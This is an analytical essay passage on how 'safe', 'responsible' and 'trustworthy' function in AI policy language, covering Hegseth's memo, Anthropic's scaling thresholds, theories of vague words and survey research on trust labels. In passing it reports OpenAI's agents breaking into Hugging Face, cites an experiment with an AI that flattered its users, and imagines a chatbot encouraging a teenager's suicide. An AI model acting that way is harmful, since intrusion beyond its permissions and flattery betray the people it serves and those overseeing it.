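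The US military had its own idea of responsible AI before 2026. It adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and later built a "responsible AI" programme on them. According to the Department of Defense, it was the first military to adopt such principles. The principles required AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking steps to reduce unintended bias, and "governable" included being able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways.

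Secretary of War Pete Hegseth changed course in a memo of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He directed the department to use only models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, and to require within 180 days that its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that may endanger government systems.

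Hegseth put the order on contracts under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", with the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The paragraph below neither defines the term nor uses it again. He defined it in a speech at SpaceX the same month. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez's article for the department's news service, reports that Hegseth said responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely" and within the laws that govern the department. He added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

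Hegseth kept the term "responsible AI" but changed what it required, although Defense One (2026) read the memo as treating "responsible AI" as one of the "blockers" he wanted to remove. An official assessing a drone that picks its own targets would once have had to ask whether somebody could switch it off. Under Hegseth's definition, she would ask whether the system was accurate, secure and lawful, and would consider the off switch only if some other rule required it.

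This definition is more specific than those most AI companies give. Lawyers can argue about what is lawful and engineers can test what is secure, although "objectively truthful" is vague enough that the memo gave officials 90 days to devise benchmarks for it. But the word "responsible" now adds little, because the department already had to obey the law. The definition is most useful for what it excludes. Under it, a supplier that forbids a lawful use cannot provide "responsible AI", however careful it is. Hegseth also excluded "equitable AI" by name.

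The word "responsible" did little to justify the order. Hegseth argued mainly for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a system may not do what its operators intend. The order would mean the same without "responsible AI" in its heading, and he had the authority to issue it anyway. He may have kept the term for administrative convenience. The department already had guidance on "responsible AI", and the memo told officials to bring all existing guidance into line, which is easier if the name stays the same.

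"Security" was the more powerful word. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two rulings. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer might well call the same ability a safeguard, because it could help stop a dangerous use. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. By the firm's account, neither ruling depended on what "responsible" means, so we can't tell from them whether anyone accepts Hegseth's definition.

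### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic's announcement in November is harder to reconcile with the view that these words mean whatever the speaker needs. Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of better AI, which the signatories of the November statement oppose. Mowshowitz calls this the company's "core business plan". If Anthropic had promised only to do such research responsibly, it could have claimed to be keeping that promise at any speed, but its policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress.

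In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, which METR reviewed. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR itself calculated 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

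The review was part of a broader study, for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported the finding the same day.

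The estimate is uncertain. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the main estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Friendly and hostile readers could therefore agree on what doubling means and still disagree about whether the pace had doubled.

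Anthropic had warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had done so, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that a document dated 9 November and published with Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". He thinks both statements can be true, since the document is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the research is going.

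The announcement may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could make that criticism only because there was a threshold, since nobody could have calculated how much less responsible Anthropic had become.

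The definition was only one cause of the disclosure. A company that sells shares in the United States can be liable for misleading investors, and after METR's report Anthropic would have found it hard to claim that it was far from the threshold. METR would probably have published its estimate even if the policy had contained no threshold, so the public would have known most of the facts anyway. But the threshold meant that Anthropic had to give a yes-or-no answer about how fast its research was going, which the word "responsible" would not have required.

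Crossing the threshold did not make Anthropic slow down. The policy in force since February does not require the company to pause for that reason alone, and the company's shares went on sale nine days later.

### Comparison with Nixon

Amodei's October post is the closest of these texts to Nixon's speech. Nixon began with the confidentiality of priests, lawyers and married couples, which nearly everyone respects, and ended with his own tapes. Amodei began with a model held back until its protections were ready and biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them, and used such examples to defend staying at the front of the race. But his examples were sacrifices by his own company, so they are better evidence of its intentions than Nixon's examples were of his. Readers can still accept all nine of Amodei's examples and doubt that they justify the race.

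Nixon replaced a legal doctrine with a word that everyone approves of. Hegseth did the reverse, taking such a word and making it mean little more than obeying the law. Anthropic asked for limits that the law did not impose.

The strongest resemblance to Watergate is in the evidence that Anthropic withheld. METR reports that the company redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, and that it described its aim as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible precaution for a company that fears a race, but any business would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. Nixon's argument that he was protecting future presidents also served his own interests. However, METR's staff had read the evidence, whereas investigators had not heard the tapes when Nixon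 made his case in August 1973. METR's staff were also free to publish their main conclusions and to tell readers that much of the supporting evidence was missing.

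## Do other theories of vague language explain the usage better?

Philosophers, a political theorist and a scholar of organisations have also noticed that people fight over words such as "order", "democracy" and "culture" without agreeing on what they mean, but they explain it differently from McGee. Their theories differ most clearly in what they predict when somebody asks a speaker for a definition. Some fit particular episodes in the AI debate better than McGee's does.

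### A word left open to build a coalition

In *Emancipations*, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau (1996) explains the empty signifier with the word "order". He imagines a society so disorganised that people want some kind of order and hardly care which. "Order" then stands for whatever is missing. Political parties compete to present their own programmes as the way to supply it, and the winner leads the others, a position he calls hegemony. The groups behind such a word are united mainly by an opponent. For example, a strike over wages and a protest against censorship have different aims, but under a repressive regime people see both as acts against the regime.

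Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, apply this theory to the European expert group's 2019 guidelines, which describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They match "lawful" to lawyers, "ethical" to ethicists, and "robust" to the AI industry and its engineers. An engineer can take "trustworthy" to mean that a system doesn't fail, while an ethicist can take it to mean that the system treats people fairly. In reply to critics who had complained that the phrase was vague, they argue that it had to be, because a more exact one would have driven away at least one of the groups, and the EU needed all three before it could legislate.

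Stamboliev and Christiaens also argue that industry's meaning dominates, and find evidence of this throughout the guidelines. The expert group wanted "to best support AI development, deployment and use" and to give European producers a competitive advantage over American and Chinese companies. Stamboliev and Christiaens compare ethics to a fire extinguisher because it is mostly used to deal with the effects of systems that companies have already decided to build.

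The guidelines acknowledge that conflicts will arise, but the only section about them covers conflicts between ethical principles, such as autonomy and the prevention of harm. It leaves out conflicts between ethics and profit. Stamboliev and Christiaens give the example of an Amazon tool for screening job applications, which was biased against women. They see this as a conflict between fairness and cheap screening. In its companion recommendations, the group expected half of all employees to need substantial retraining within four years. It asked governments to help workers adapt to AI, but gave little thought to workers who might not want an algorithm to manage them.

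The guidelines' checklist also addresses a "you" who runs the company. The question "Did you assess the type and scope of data in your data sets?" makes sense for a manager, but not for an applicant the system has rejected. The departments the guidelines list as participants, such as human resources and quality assurance, are all inside the company.

Some of this evidence is weak. A checklist for developers has to address developers. Robustness isn't only an industry demand, since a patient has more to lose from an unreliable diagnosis than the manufacturer does. The recruitment tool didn't benefit Amazon, which abandoned it. But the document discusses the ethics of a commercial technology at length without a section on conflicts between ethics and profit. That omission and Metzinger's account of how the group's "red lines" became "critical concerns" both suggest that industry had the greater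 influence.

"Trustworthy" may not be empty in Laclau's strict sense, though. He distinguishes an empty word from an equivocal one, which has a full meaning in each context, but one that varies between contexts. If engineers take "trustworthy" to mean "robust" and lawyers take it to mean "lawful", the word is equivocal. His theory also requires an excluded opponent, and Stamboliev and Christiaens don't clearly identify one. American and Chinese competitors are the obvious candidates, but Google and IBM, both American, had representatives in the expert group.

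The November 2026 statement against Anthropic is a better example of Laclau's theory. Its signatories wanted anything from a pause to faster development. They had to agree that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI company, but not on what a safe AI company would do.

If a word holds a coalition together because its meaning is left open, fixing that meaning should strain the coalition. An ideograph, by contrast, can survive a definition, as "family" did in the Polish party programmes. Events in Europe fit the first pattern fairly well. Airbus had a representative in the group that wrote the guidelines. In July 2025, after the AI Act had attached duties and fines to the general goal, Airbus was among more than forty European companies that signed an open letter asking the European Commission for a two-year pause. The EU postponed the high-risk duties a year later. But companies resist expensive duties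 whatever a law calls them, so cost alone may explain the letter.

### The charge of "ethics washing"

Some critics of the guidelines had a simpler explanation, "ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing" that means using ethical language to win approval or avoid regulation without changing what one does. Metzinger used the term in the title of his article about the expert group. In the same year, the philosopher Luciano Floridi warned of "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles suit what it already does. Companies had many principles to choose from, as Brent Mittelstadt had counted more than 80 frameworks for AI ethics. In 2022 Luke Munn called AI ethics useless because nobody could enforce it.

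Defenders of the guidelines replied that the expert group never had the power to enforce anything. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated its work for the Commission, pointed out that binding rules were a job for legislators. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 against "ethics bashing", by which she meant dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse its vocabulary. Stamboliev and Christiaens add that a company that wants ethicists to approve its products has to offer them something in return. Ethicists can threaten to withhold approval, which gives them a little bargaining power.

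If ethicists keep cooperating, they lend their authority to decisions that companies have largely made already, and industry may eventually absorb them completely, so that "ethical" means little more than "good for business". If they refuse, they lose the influence that comes with taking part. Stamboliev and Christiaens favour open conflict, in which ethicists promote their own meaning of "trustworthy AI" even at the expense of robustness. Sacrificing robustness is hard to accept, because a medical system that keeps failing is not ethical either.

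A similar conflict is already under way over the phrase "AI ethics". Romele (2024), in *« Éthique de l'intelligence artificielle » comme signifiant flottant*, examined articles published between May and August 2023 in eight newspapers from France, Italy, Britain and Germany. He found that public institutions used the phrase to talk about rules, researchers used it to criticise, and companies used it to present ethics as a problem that technology can solve. He calls the phrase a "floating signifier", Laclau's term for a word that rival political projects try to give different meanings.

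The charge of ethics washing is only partly convincing as an account of European policy. If "trustworthy" was meant to keep binding law away, it failed, because the EU passed the AI Act five years after the guidelines and put the word in the Act's purpose clause. Industry may still have used the guidelines to influence what that law required. The charge also implies that companies don't mean what they say, which McGee's theory does not assume and which is much harder to prove.

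### Retreating to a technical meaning

A speaker can also benefit from a word with two fairly clear meanings. Most words have several related senses, which linguists call polysemy. This is usually harmless, but it becomes strategic when a speaker gains by leaving more than one sense open. Insinuation works similarly. President George W. Bush used to cite *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens, as an example of a bad Supreme Court decision. Opponents of abortion could hear a promise to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, although he had said only what nearly everybody believes.

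*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni, describes a practice it calls "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". Researchers or companies give a familiar word a narrow technical definition but use it where the public will hear the familiar meaning. If anyone objects, they retreat to the definition. "Alignment", for example, suggests harmony between a machine and human values, but developers often measure it by something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers match people's expressed preferences. A speaker can glosslight without meaning to deceive, if the misunderstanding was foreseeable.

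LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni distinguish glosslighting from an empty signifier, which has no settled meaning and unites different demands. A glosslighting term has several plausible meanings, and the speaker can emphasize a different one for each audience. Somebody who asks what the term means will therefore get a clear answer, though perhaps a disappointing one. The appendix to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* translates such terms into literal descriptions. It refers readers from "trustworthiness" to "honesty", which it translates as "Reliability under specific benchmarks".

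The European guidelines have a similar structure. Their title suggests that readers can trust a machine, and a defender can fall back on the glossary's definitions when somebody objects.

"Safe" has no entry in the appendix and fits less well, though it has a familiar meaning, roughly "this won't hurt me", and a developer's framework could provide a narrow one. A company would be glosslighting if its chatbot encouraged a teenager to commit suicide and the company replied that the model was safe because it had stayed below the thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement.

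But companies sometimes appeal to a broader meaning instead of retreating to the narrow one. When OpenAI defended dropping persuasion from its framework, it also appealed to its "wider safety stack", a broader and vaguer idea of safety than the one critics were asking about. Anthropic similarly preferred the "plain meaning" of "catastrophic risk" to California's figures.

If Khlaaf and Myers West are right about "safety case" and "red-teaming", those terms reverse the usual pattern, because their technical meaning impresses the audience while their loose meaning describes what happened.

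Glosslighting only works if the speaker has a definition to retreat to, and developers have no exact one for "safe enough to release". The technical meaning also has to stay fairly stable, or the speaker couldn't rely on it. "Alignment" can keep the same meaning for a researcher even if the company's needs change, whereas the meaning of an ideograph should change with those needs.

### When both sides have good arguments

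In the theories discussed so far, vagueness mostly serves somebody's interests. The Scottish philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that people could disagree about a word forever and still argue honestly. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he points out that people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils agree on what "painted in oils" means, while people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may have different ideas of art. No laboratory test can settle their dispute. He thought that "democracy" and "social justice" were like "art" in this respect.

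Gallie imagines a bowling championship with no points and no judges. One team relies on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they sincerely believe it plays the game best. They can give reasons, and sometimes win over a rival's supporters, but no rule could settle the matter.

For a concept to be contested in this way, people must use it to praise an achievement that has several parts, which they can rank differently. The achievement must also be able to change unpredictably, and each side must know that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie saw that a mere confusion, in which people used one word for different things, could meet all these conditions. He therefore also required that the rivals all look back to an example whose authority they accept, and that their competition plausibly help to develop what was good in it.

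Asking whether a valve meets safety integrity level 4 is like the question about oil paint, while asking whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company" is more like the question about art. The signatories of the November statement put the most weight on a company's own restraint, while Amodei puts more on its influence over the rest of the industry. Developers and critics also have something close to a shared example in the engineering of reactors, railways and aircraft, which both invoke when they argue about safety cases.

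"Anthropic refrains from dangerous work" and "the world is in less danger with Anthropic in it" are different claims, and the first could be false and the second true. The dispute is probably more than a confusion between them, because even after the claims were separated, each side would still insist that its own was the one that mattered for calling a company safe. Gallie noticed that people also go on arguing about art and democracy after somebody has explained that they are using the words differently.

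His final condition is harder to meet. Argument over what counts as safe has encouraged companies to publish thresholds and let outsiders review their work. But Gallie accepted that competition over a word could do more harm than good, or even prevent the achievement that the word praises. This would happen if a race between companies that each claimed to be the safe one ended in disaster.

Gallie expected people to argue for their use of a word, whereas McGee thought an ideograph could take the place of an argument. Anthropic has done both with "responsible". In October, Amodei defended his idea of responsible conduct by listing decisions that had cost the company money. The passage in Anthropic's policy about "responsible developers" losing influence gives no reason why such companies ought to be at the front, so readers have to supply their own.

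### Keeping the praise and changing the content

In 1938, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a more direct method, persuasive definition, in which a speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps the feelings attached to it. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, a page from the French national research organisation CNRS, analyses his example. Two people are discussing a friend. One says that he isn't cultured, because he has little education and knows few books. The other replies that true culture means imagination and originality, which the friend has. She doesn't correct any facts about him, but changes what a person needs to be praised as cultured.

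Hegseth's redefinition of "responsible AI" as truthful, secure and lawful follows this pattern closely, and he even claimed in his memo to be "clarifying" the term. *Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1997) quotes a parody by Aldous Huxley in which the brewers' newspapers praise a "true temperance" that allows wine at every meal and several large whiskies in the evening. Hegseth's definition is less absurd, but it implies that a supplier could fail to be responsible by forbidding a lawful use, which might be just as surprising to a reader who remembered the old principles.

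McGee's theory explains this episode less well, because an ideograph names an ill-defined goal and Hegseth made the goal more definite. Stevenson's theory expects this change, since he wrote that a persuasive definition usually gives a word "greater precision within the boundaries of its customary vagueness" (quoted in CNRS). The Polish party did much the same when it narrowed "family" to a married couple with children.

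Persuasive definitions can be honest. Aberdein's example is a remark, attributed to Gandhi, that defines victory as an outcome in which the defeated do not hate the victor. This is unlikely to mislead anyone and may make a listener think. Aberdein proposes that such a definition is legitimate if the speaker makes clear which theory it depends on and justifies the change in meaning. If a serious argument depends on the definition, the speaker should also explain why the old word, and not a new one, should be used for the new meaning.

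Hegseth met the first part of this test by announcing that he was replacing "utopian idealism" with "realism". He gave reasons for the new policy, mainly speed, but none for calling it "responsible". Anthropic's February announcement similarly did not explain why a policy without the general promise to pause should still be called "responsible".

Stevenson's theory describes what a speaker does with a word, while McGee's describes the standing the word already has. They are complementary, because a persuasive definition works only if people already admire the word. Hegseth rejected "equitable", for example, and would have had no reason to redefine it.

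### In defence of leaving words undefined

Eric Eisenberg, an American communication scholar, challenged the idea that clear language is always better. He argued in "Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication" (1984) that the members of an organisation have different goals but still need to cooperate. A vague statement of purpose lets them agree in general while each interprets it differently, which he called "unified diversity". It also lets an organisation change its methods without abandoning its purpose. Eisenberg recognised that the same vagueness helps people in power keep their positions and deny what they seemed to promise.

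An AI company may employ some people who fear human extinction and others who sell subscriptions. Both groups can accept "building AI safely" as a reason for their work, though they might never agree on anything more exact. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy under the same name. Keeping the name may have made it easier for the company to correct mistakes and to withdraw its promise to pause.

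Eisenberg's theory suggests that an organisation should be vague about its purpose but exact where people have to coordinate their work. The developers' frameworks mostly fit this pattern, using "safe" in the introduction and setting detailed thresholds later. But their rules for deciding whether to release a dangerous model are loose, even though engineers, managers and board members have to coordinate on that decision.

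The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a better reason for leaving such decisions open. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart said that rules have an "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and they have not yet decided what they want in the ones they miss. If they try to fix the answers in advance, they will sometimes get them wrong. It can be wiser to use a general word and let somebody decide unforeseen cases as they arise.

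One of Hart's own examples was safety. No legislature could list every way a worker might be injured, and Hart noted that it may instead require an industry to provide "safe systems" of work and leave the detailed rules to an agency that knows the different trades.

This argument is stronger for AI than for parks because the technology changes so quickly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in fell far short of the casualties or the billion dollars of property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. An official who had to decide whether OpenAI's testing was "safe" could still have considered the break-in. An exact definition prevents a company from arguing its way out of a rule, but it also excludes dangers that legislators didn't foresee.

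Hart's defence depends on who makes the later decision. In his examples, a court or public agency makes it, not the driver who wants to enter the park. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider first judges whether a high-risk system's remaining risk is acceptable, but a regulator can investigate and disagree, so the defence at least partly applies. It does not apply to a company that writes its own rule, decides what the rule means and can amend it afterwards.

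An open legal standard should also become more definite with use, as courts and agencies decide cases and explain their reasons. McGee compared accepted uses of an ideograph to precedents, but nobody has to write those uses down or follow them. It is too early to tell whether "acceptable" will work as a legal standard or an ideograph in Europe, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

### What happens when somebody asks for a definition

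| Theory | What a speaker should do when asked to define the word | Closest example in the AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideograph (McGee) | Appeal to common sense, or choose a meaning that supports the act in question | "Responsible developers" in Anthropic's policy |
| Empty signifier (Laclau) | Avoid a definition, or give a list with something for every ally | "Trustworthy" in the 2019 European guidelines |
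| Strategic polysemy (*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*) | Give a narrow technical meaning, then go on using the word in public as before | "Alignment" |
| Essentially contested concept (Gallie) | Give a definition and argue for it, without convincing everyone | Whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company" |
| Persuasive definition (Stevenson) | Offer a new definition and present it as the true one | Hegseth's "responsible AI" |
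| Strategic ambiguity (Eisenberg) | Give colleagues working rules but keep the shared purpose vague | The Responsible Scaling Policy's nine versions |
| Open texture (Hart) | Give clear examples and say who will decide the rest | "Acceptable" risk in the EU's AI Act, in part |

"Trustworthy" fits the idea of an empty signifier best, at least in the looser sense that Stamboliev and Christiaens use. The European expert group, NIST and the United Nations each explained the word with a list that included something nearly everyone would want.

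"Responsible" fits Stevenson's theory best. President Biden's executive order connected it with collective bargaining, Texas with relief from licensing, and Hegseth with weapons that a supplier may not restrict. No engineering tradition makes any of these meanings look wrong, so a speaker can attach almost any policy to the word and keep the approval it carries.

"Safe" is closest to an essentially contested concept. Its long history in engineering gives critics a standard to hold a company to, and people on both sides of the argument about Anthropic give reasons for how they use the word. McGee's theory still better explains passages that give no reasons and rely on the word alone to justify a decision.

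## Do the words persuade anyone?

In McGee's theory, an ideograph works because its audience already approves of it. Researchers can partly test whether "safe", "responsible" and "trustworthy" work this way by studying how people react to them. The words might make people trust a product more, or make them more willing to support a policy. They might also lead people to ask fewer questions about what the speaker means, which would be closest to the effect McGee described.

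A clean test would present the same AI system to two groups and describe it as "trustworthy" to only one. Researchers have rarely done this. Most have tested certification labels, which also indicate that somebody has checked the system. A patient who trusts a certified scanner more may be responding to the check rather than the wording of the certificate.

### Trust in a product

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, which companies can earn by passing an audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if they had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses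 and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

The same people gave both ratings, and no control group rated the systems twice without a label. Participants who had just read about a label could guess which way the researchers expected the second rating to go. A year later, *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported a preregistered study, one whose plan was published beforehand. Seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

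de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by comparing people who saw a "trustworthy AI" label with people who did not. In the largest of their three experiments, 846 people, nearly all living in Britain, judged fictional AI systems. Trust in a system's competence averaged 5.06 out of 7 with the label and 4.27 without it. Willingness to use the system averaged 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without. The label helped about as much when the AI screened job applications as when it recommended songs.

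However, people who saw the label also read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria from the European expert group. The others read that their system "has not received a certification label", which may have sounded like a bad sign. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to an endorsement, but not how much the word "trustworthy" contributes.

The same experiment found that people trusted an unlabelled system less when they also judged a labelled one. If this happens in real markets, companies have a reason to seek the label even if it attracts few customers, because they could lose customers without it. But *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that the absence of a label did less harm. Pfeuffer showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light rating for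 trustworthiness. People judged the unrated products about as favourably as those with a middling rating.

John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy came closer to isolating the word's effect in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025). They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about AI in cars. The word made no significant difference to how people judged particular scenarios, but those who had read about "trustworthy" AI expected the technology to be easier to use and considered it more benevolent. This supports Metzinger's objection that the word encourages people to see a machine as able to wish them well.

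A change of wording may have little effect once people have the product in front of them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people and an AI that flattered its users. Some people saw a warning about the flattery or its effects, and others saw no label. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the AI's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, which is a small effect. They had even less effect on how much its advice swayed people. Reassuring words might also change what people say about an AI more than how they use it, but evidence about warnings alone can't establish that.

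### Support for a policy

"Safety" is popular in polls about AI policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, found that they preferred mandatory "safety and security standards" to every alternative offered. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred faster development.

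Gallup did not examine which rules people had in mind, so someone thinking of deepfakes and someone thinking of engineered viruses could have given the same answer. We would expect this when people support an ill-defined goal. But the question also included a drawback, slower development, so people were responding to more than a pleasant word.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more controlled study, a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Participants compared policies whose features varied at random, which let researchers estimate the effect of each feature. In every country, people preferred regulation aimed at safety to regulation aimed at innovation. But these are different policies, so people may have chosen the aim they preferred without being persuaded by the word "safety".

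Comparing support for a general goal with support for a specific measure would reveal more. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, comes close to this. It reports that 72 per cent of officials supported regulation to ensure that AI is "safe, robust, and fair", while 52 per cent supported bias audits for AI used in employment decisions. An audit is one way to find out whether a system is fair, so some officials seem to have liked the goal more than a means of reaching it. However, stricter data privacy rules had more support than either, at 80 per cent, without any of the three adjectives, and officials may simply have thought audits were a poor policy.

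Small changes in a poll question can also produce very different results. secondraven's *What Do People Really Think About AI* contrasts two American polls from 2025. Ipsos found people almost evenly split, 42 per cent to 41, on whether AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Pew found that 50 per cent were concerned about AI and only 10 per cent excited. Both can be accurate, since a person can worry about AI and still think it worth having.

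A pollster could measure how much the word "safe" adds to support for a bill by giving everyone the same summary but calling it the "Safe AI Act" for half of them and the "AI Testing Act" for the rest. Searches as of December 2026 found no such experiment. The popularity of AI safety rules is therefore good evidence that people share the goal, but poor evidence that the word wins support for a policy they would otherwise reject.

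### Do people stop asking for details?

Before their survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label. Several welcomed it because they would not have to check the criteria themselves. They would therefore demand less detail, but that can be sensible. Airline passengers, for example, do not inspect the engines, and most would not know what to look for.

Other reactions were more sceptical. Interviewees wanted to know who awarded the label and how the criteria worked. One described the criteria as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". Eleven of the twelve thought "security" covered what they had expected, but only two thought the same of "fair user interaction".

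OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment that measured vigilance directly. The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system reported more trust than the others (3.53 against 3.19) and less vigilance (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, the system's reliability mattered much more than the certificate, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did. Experience therefore largely undid the certificate's small effect on vigilance, but few people can check a claim about bioweapons or runaway AI by using a system.

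The second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues seems to point in the opposite direction. It compared a plain "trustworthy AI" label with one that also listed the European expert group's seven requirements. Among 232 people, the longer label raised trust in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points out of 7. This suggests that people value detail, but the longer label may have worked mainly by adding more words that people approve of. The requirements include "transparency" and "accountability", which do not specify what the system had to do. A label that listed test results instead would help separate the two explanations.

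Food research offers a better test of what happens when people learn a definition. The US Department of Agriculture lets producers call meat "natural" if it is minimally processed and contains no artificial ingredients. The definition does not cover how the animal was raised, so "natural" beef may come from cattle given growth hormones. In *Is the Natural Label Misleading?* (2018), Konstantinos Syrengelas, Karen DeLong and colleagues asked American steak buyers to choose between steaks with different labels and prices, and gave only half of them the official definition. People who did not know the definition would pay over a dollar a pound extra for "natural" steak, while those who had read it would, on average, pay nothing extra.

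"Natural" therefore raised the price only while people could fill in the meaning for themselves, which is very close to McGee's idea. "Safe" might work differently, because a demanding official definition could reassure people, whereas the official meaning of "natural" disappointed those who had imagined a healthier animal. Shoppers also choose a steak with nobody there to dispute the label, but when an AI company calls itself safe in front of legislators, its critics usually reply.

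Some evidence suggests that people do care what a certificate covers. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) found that for high-risk uses, people put more trust in a certificate for the application itself than in one for the development process or the company's management system. This is a problem for "responsible", which describes the developer. Most Americans also want outsiders to do the checking. In a Gallup poll listed by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, 72 per cent said that independent experts should run safety tests on AI.

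### What people mean by "safe", and whom they believe

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans whether they trusted AI to be safe, and two thirds said they did not. When people explained in their own words why AI was unsafe, their main reason was inaccuracy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track inaccuracy as a danger, so a company could meet every commitment in it with a chatbot that regularly gets medicine doses wrong.

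*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI risk have increased public interest in regulating AI, and argues that appeals to existential risk may be a poor way to mobilise people. If so, the public supports "safety" mostly when the word refers to more immediate and ordinary harms.

Most people also doubt the speakers. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops as concern over job losses* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of Americans do not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), more people distrusted AI companies than trusted them, though the same was true of every other institution in the poll, including news organisations. Summing up its interviews with Americans, YouGov said they want AI that earns trust "through proof rather than hype".

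People who doubt that businesses will use AI responsibly are still using "responsibly" as the standard, so their doubt doesn't mean that they reject the word. For the test of acceptance, the polls suggest that the public shares the goals named by "safe" and "responsible" but gives companies limited credit for claiming to pursue them. Courts have to answer the separate question of whether a reasonable person would rely on such a claim.

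### Can a short experiment test a word learned over years?

A defender of McGee could object that people learn ideographs over years, so nobody should expect one label in a fifteen-minute survey to reproduce the effect. De Almeida and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that their label was new to people and that long exposure might change its effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, also leaves the effects of repeated exposure to future work.

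The objection is fair for a new logo or a coined phrase such as "responsible scaling", but much weaker for "safe", which every participant has known since childhood. If years of use have taught people to respond to the word without reflection, a single sentence should trigger that response, as it does in a political speech. An experiment that changed only this word would therefore be a reasonable test of McGee's theory.

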